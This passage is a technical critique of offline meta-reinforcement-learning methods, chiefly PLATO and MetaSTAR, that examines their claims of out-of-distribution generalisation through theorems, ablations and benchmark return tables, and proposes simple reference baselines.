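averaged over steps and over its own actions a. The second part rewards some randomness in the actions. The critic trains with its usual squared error, and only on recorded transitions.

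Jeong and colleagues justify this choice with a worst-case theorem. If a share b of the critic's data comes from a model whose transition probabilities are off by ε, the error in Q can reach a constant times γbε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, dividing by 0.01 magnifies the model's error a hundredfold. Training the critic without model-generated data removes this term.

But the theorem covers only the values of real tasks, and PLATO also uses the critic at z̃, where it has no training targets. If the policy is unreliable on an unfamiliar z, the critic is likely to be too. The models' predicted rewards don't supply the missing targets, because PLATO uses them only to calculate the disagreement. PLATO therefore trains the policy to follow the critic's extrapolation, and nothing in training checks whether that extrapolation is right.

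### Whether outward is the right direction

Pushing z away from the centre helps only if new tasks lie in that direction. Jeong and colleagues assume that the representations of out-of-support tasks are, on average, at least as far from the centre as those of training tasks. They tested this on four task families by dividing the average distance for out-of-support tasks by the average distance for training tasks. The ratio was 1.24 on Cheetah-Vel, 1.19 on Ant-Goal, 1.08 on Ant-Dir and 0.87 on Walker-Mass. The assumption fails on Walker-Mass, but PLATO still has the highest average return there.

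A larger distance doesn't guarantee that the push lands near the new tasks. If an ideal encoder placed the headings of Ant-Dir on a circle of radius 1, the test headings would be about 2.2 times as far from the training centre as the training headings. The measured ratio is 1.08, which suggests a much less orderly map. Even on the ideal circle, a straight push would miss. With α = 1.5, the setting for Ant-Dir, it would move the outermost training heading from 90 degrees to about 73 degrees and to almost twice the radius, while the test headings start at 45 degrees and stay on the circle. A straight push suits task families that vary along a line, such as speed or mass.

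The encoder also squashes each number in z to between −1 and 1. The formula for z̃ has no such limit, so the policy may train on values that the encoder could not produce from any context.

Jeong and colleagues deliberately tested a case where new tasks do not lie outward from the training tasks, as the method assumes. They trained on the outer goals of Ant-Goal and tested on the inner ones. A random push then did better than an outward one, and PLATO did about as well as CSRO. The models' disagreement could not be used to detect this, because it rose in the outward direction and stayed flat in the inward one, so someone has to know the layout of the tasks in advance.

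A further result bounds the difference in return between an out-of-support task and a training task:

|J(new) − J(training)| ≤ L · α σ (d_max/d̄)²,

up to small terms. L limits how fast the return can change with z, and d_max is the largest distance from the centre. The bound applies if the push reaches the new task. It holds equally for a policy that never practised on z̃, if that policy's return is as smooth, so it doesn't show that the practice helps. Raising α also makes the bound looser.

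### Taking PLATO apart

Jeong and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time on six task families. Replacing the outward direction with a random one raised returns on Humanoid-Dir and lowered them on the other five. Dropping the weight wₕ lowered returns on all six, and so did training the critic on imagined data. Returns fell most where the physics varied. The critic's extrapolation, though weak, therefore worked better than rewards and states predicted by the models.

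The drop in performance without the weight is hard to reconcile with the measured disagreement, u. On the stored data of out-of-support tasks, u averaged 0.00088 on Hopper-Friction and 0.0032 on Cheetah-Vel. With PLATO's λ values of 5 and 2.5 for these families, the weights are 0.996 and 0.992. To halve them, u would have to reach 0.2 and 0.4, more than a hundred times the measured averages. Disagreement may be much greater along imagined steps than on stored data. If it isn't, the weight has almost no effect and the drop without it is mostly noise. In a separate test of several values of λ, including zero, most final returns were within one standard deviation of each other.

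### Results with stored context

These experiments use the offline test, so they don't measure context shift. This test is suitable for supporting claims about the policy, but its scores overestimate performance in deployment.

The table gives average returns over five seeds, first on the training tasks and then on the out-of-support tasks.

| Test-bed | Offline PEARL | FOCAL | CSRO | ER-TRL | PLATO |
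|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 183 → −31 | 589 → 68 | 547 → −17 | 605 → 67 | 617 → 139 |
| Ant-Goal | −242 → −491 | −218 → −480 | −214 → −527 | −207 → −489 | −215 → −472 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −73 → −230 | −69 → −199 | −68 → −188 | −64 → −201 | −61 → −179 |
| Humanoid-Dir | 688 → 687 | 550 → 499 | 632 → 624 | 529 → 457 | 858 → 806 |
| Hopper-Mass | 524 → 402 | 503 → 467 | 556 → 494 | 502 → 444 | 584 → 508 |
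| Hopper-Friction | 517 → 366 | 526 → 334 | 584 → 358 | 521 → 357 | 526 → 369 |
| Walker-Mass | 298 → 321 | 270 → 340 | 311 → 315 | 373 → 366 | 507 → 401 |
| Walker-Friction | 416 → 347 | 333 → 287 | 386 → 361 | 493 → 454 | 682 → 649 |

PLATO has the highest out-of-support average on all eight families, which is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the next best method is large compared with the noise on only three of them: Ant-Dir, Humanoid-Dir and Walker-Friction. On Hopper-Friction, the lead is 3 points, with standard deviations of about 30. Jeong and colleagues set four of PLATO's parameters separately for each family, and an offline learner would have no out-of-support returns to guide such choices.

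Much of PLATO's improvement over CSRO, the method it is built on, also appears on the training tasks. On Walker-Friction, PLATO leads by 288 points outside the training range and by 296 on the training tasks. The leads are 182 and 226 on Humanoid-Dir, and 86 and 196 on Walker-Mass. In these three families, practice on imagined tasks seems to make the policy better in general. The lead is clearly larger outside the range, as the argument for PLATO implies, only on Ant-Dir, Ant-Goal and Hopper-Friction. On the two Mass families, PLATO also makes its actions more random when the models disagree, so the gain there may not come from the imagined steps alone.

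Offline PEARL has a return of 687 on Humanoid-Dir, higher than every older encoder designed to separate tasks or suppress behaviour, including UNICORN at 580. PEARL also leads them on the training tasks, so this result is not strong evidence that such encoders handle tasks outside the range worse. The reward is also a poor test of direction, because the humanoid gets 5 points per step for staying upright and only 0.25 for each metre per second in the right direction. Standing still for all 200 steps would score about 1,000, more than any method did. The returns mainly measure how long the robot stays on its feet, which explains why they barely drop on tasks outside the training range.

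By the same check, every method did worse in the two ant families than an ant that stood still would have, if the published returns are plain sums of the stated rewards, as their size suggests. In Ant-Dir, standing still would earn 1 point per step for staying upright, or about 200 per episode, while the best out-of-support score was PLATO's 139. In Ant-Goal, an ant that never left the start would lose at most about 453, and every method lost more.

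On Cheetah-Vel, the test speeds differ from the nearest training speed by 0.8 on average. An agent that held that nearest speed would lose 160 in return over an episode, plus penalties for effort and for the time spent accelerating. PLATO's return of −179 is therefore consistent with an agent that identifies the right end of the training range but barely extrapolates beyond it.

Access to more data from the test task does not solve the problem either. Jeong and colleagues compared PLATO with MerPO, an older method that updates its weights on each test task's stored data. On Ant-Dir, MerPO scored 678 on the training tasks, higher than PLATO, but only 70 on tasks outside the training range. On Hopper-Mass, it scored slightly higher than PLATO on both sets of tasks.

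Success also fell as goals moved farther from the training region. When a robot arm had to reach goals just outside it, PLATO succeeded 53% of the time and FOCAL 43% (deviations of 9 and 13 points over three seeds). For goals in the far corners, at about 1.9 times the training radius, no method succeeded more than 10% of the time.

### Results with self-gathered context

Qian and colleagues used the online test for MetaSTAR, so their scores reflect context shift. The table gives returns in the last of five episodes, over three seeds, first on new tasks within the training range and then on tasks outside it.

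| Test-bed | CORRO | CSRO | FOCAL | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 136 → −40 | 143 → −7 | 75 → 0 | 200 → about 0 | 269 → 59 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −76 → −214 | −223 → −287 | −164 → −115 | −68 → −110 | −53 → −107 |
| Point-Robot-Sparse | 17 → 10 | 2 → 8 | 5 → 7 | 4 → 6 | 36 → 7 |
| Cheetah-Vel-Sparse | 214 → 18 | 183 → 96 | 190 → 119 | 240 → 135 | 269 → 142 |

Outside the training range, MetaSTAR is clearly the best on Ant-Dir, but its return is 78% lower than inside the range. On the two speed families, its out-of-range lead over UNICORN is within the noise. On Cheetah-Vel, FOCAL does better outside the range than inside it, though its in-range score has a standard deviation of 45.

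On Point-Robot-Sparse, MetaSTAR loses the large advantage it has within the training range. Outside that range it scores 7 ± 2, against 10 ± 3 for CORRO, and all five methods score similarly. The training goals leave out an eighth of the semicircle at each end. An agent that went to the end of the training range nearest the goal would be close enough to earn rewards for about half of these outer goals. With the rewards and step lengths assumed earlier, it would average roughly 26. MetaSTAR scores well below this, although the agent would never have to leave the training range, so it probably fails at finding the goal rather than at steering to an unfamiliar place.

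Nakhaei and colleagues also let the agent gather its own context, with six seeds, but their "out-of-distribution" tests mix two kinds of task. In the three families where only speed varies, the new speeds fill gaps inside the range. The cheetah, for instance, trains on speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10, and its new speeds lie between these bands. That is interpolation. In the families that vary body length and speed together, and in Hopper-Mass and Walker-Friction, the new values do lie beyond the range. These are the returns in the first episode, inside and then outside the training values:

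| Test-bed | New values | FOCAL | Temporal consistency and InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Speed | In gaps | 447 → 608 | 706 → 756 |
| Finger-Speed | In gaps | 747 → 771 | 943 → 948 |
| Walker-Speed | In gaps | 653 → 660 | 786 → 773 |
| Cheetah, length and speed | Beyond range | 825 → 827 | 935 → 866 |
| Finger, length and speed | Beyond range | 863 → 787 | 972 → 887 |
| Walker, length and speed | Beyond range | 899 → 658 | 937 → 788 |
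| Hopper-Mass | Beyond range | 535 → 547 | 566 → 583 |
| Walker-Friction | Beyond range | 522 → 474 | 578 → 474 |

The full method outperforms FOCAL in most comparisons, partly because of its latent states. When every method used latent states and had a few episodes to adapt, adding temporal consistency (predicting several steps ahead) to InfoNCE raised the return from 755 to 968 on Cheetah-Speed and from 869 to 979 on Finger-Speed, where the test tasks fall in gaps between training tasks. Outside the training range, it made almost no difference for the cheetah (865 and 861) or the walker (793 and 792), and a gain of 41 points for the finger was within the noise. Temporal consistency therefore seems to help an agent with tasks that fall between known ones, but there is no clear sign that it helps outside the training range.

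In Ant-Dir, the published test headings run from π to 1.5π and from −1.5π to −π. The training range of −π to π already includes these directions, yet the full method's return falls from 756 to 411 and FOCAL's from 678 to 369. The printed ranges may be wrong, so this result can't show whether the methods extrapolate.

### How far these benchmarks go

The three sets of experiments use "outside the range" in different ways, so their performance drops aren't comparable. MetaSTAR's drop from 269 to 59 on Ant-Dir is measured from a baseline with new tasks and self-gathered context, while PLATO's drop from 617 to 139 is measured from a baseline with training tasks and stored context. Single rows of these tables can also mislead because the experiments used three to six seeds. For example, CSRO's score of −17 on Ant-Dir has a standard deviation of 125.

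Averaging results over both ends of a range also hides differences between them. Nearly every dataset includes the cheetah running at 0.3 metres per second, since it passes through that speed as it accelerates, but there may be no data at 3.8. A method could therefore handle one end well and fail completely at the other.

All these tests vary one or two numbers within a single simulated family. Nakhaei and colleagues went further by using Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 settings, where the test problems are entirely new. With 10 training problems, their full method's success rate dropped from 84% on the training problems to 15% on the new ones. With 45, it dropped from 59% to 24%. No other method exceeded 6% on the new problems in ML10. Jeong and colleagues leave transfer between different kinds of task outside PLATO's scope.

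The published returns would be much easier to interpret alongside two reference scores that take little compute: the return of an agent that does nothing, and the return of the policy given the z of the nearest training task. A method that can't beat the second score hasn't extrapolated, however it ranks against the baselines. PLATO also needs a test with context it gathers itself, because a policy that handles an unfamiliar z poorly will also explore poorly.

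Until agents extrapolate reliably, it would help if they could recognise tasks outside their training range. Disagreement among PLATO's models is a possible signal. On Ant-Dir, the models disagreed more on every out-of-support task than on any training task. Among the out-of-support tasks, disagreement tended to be higher where CSRO's policy did worse (a rank correlation of 0.77 over ten tasks). PLATO uses the models only in training, but an agent that kept them for deployment could stop and ask for help when they disagree. The signal would first have to be tested on data the agent collects itself.
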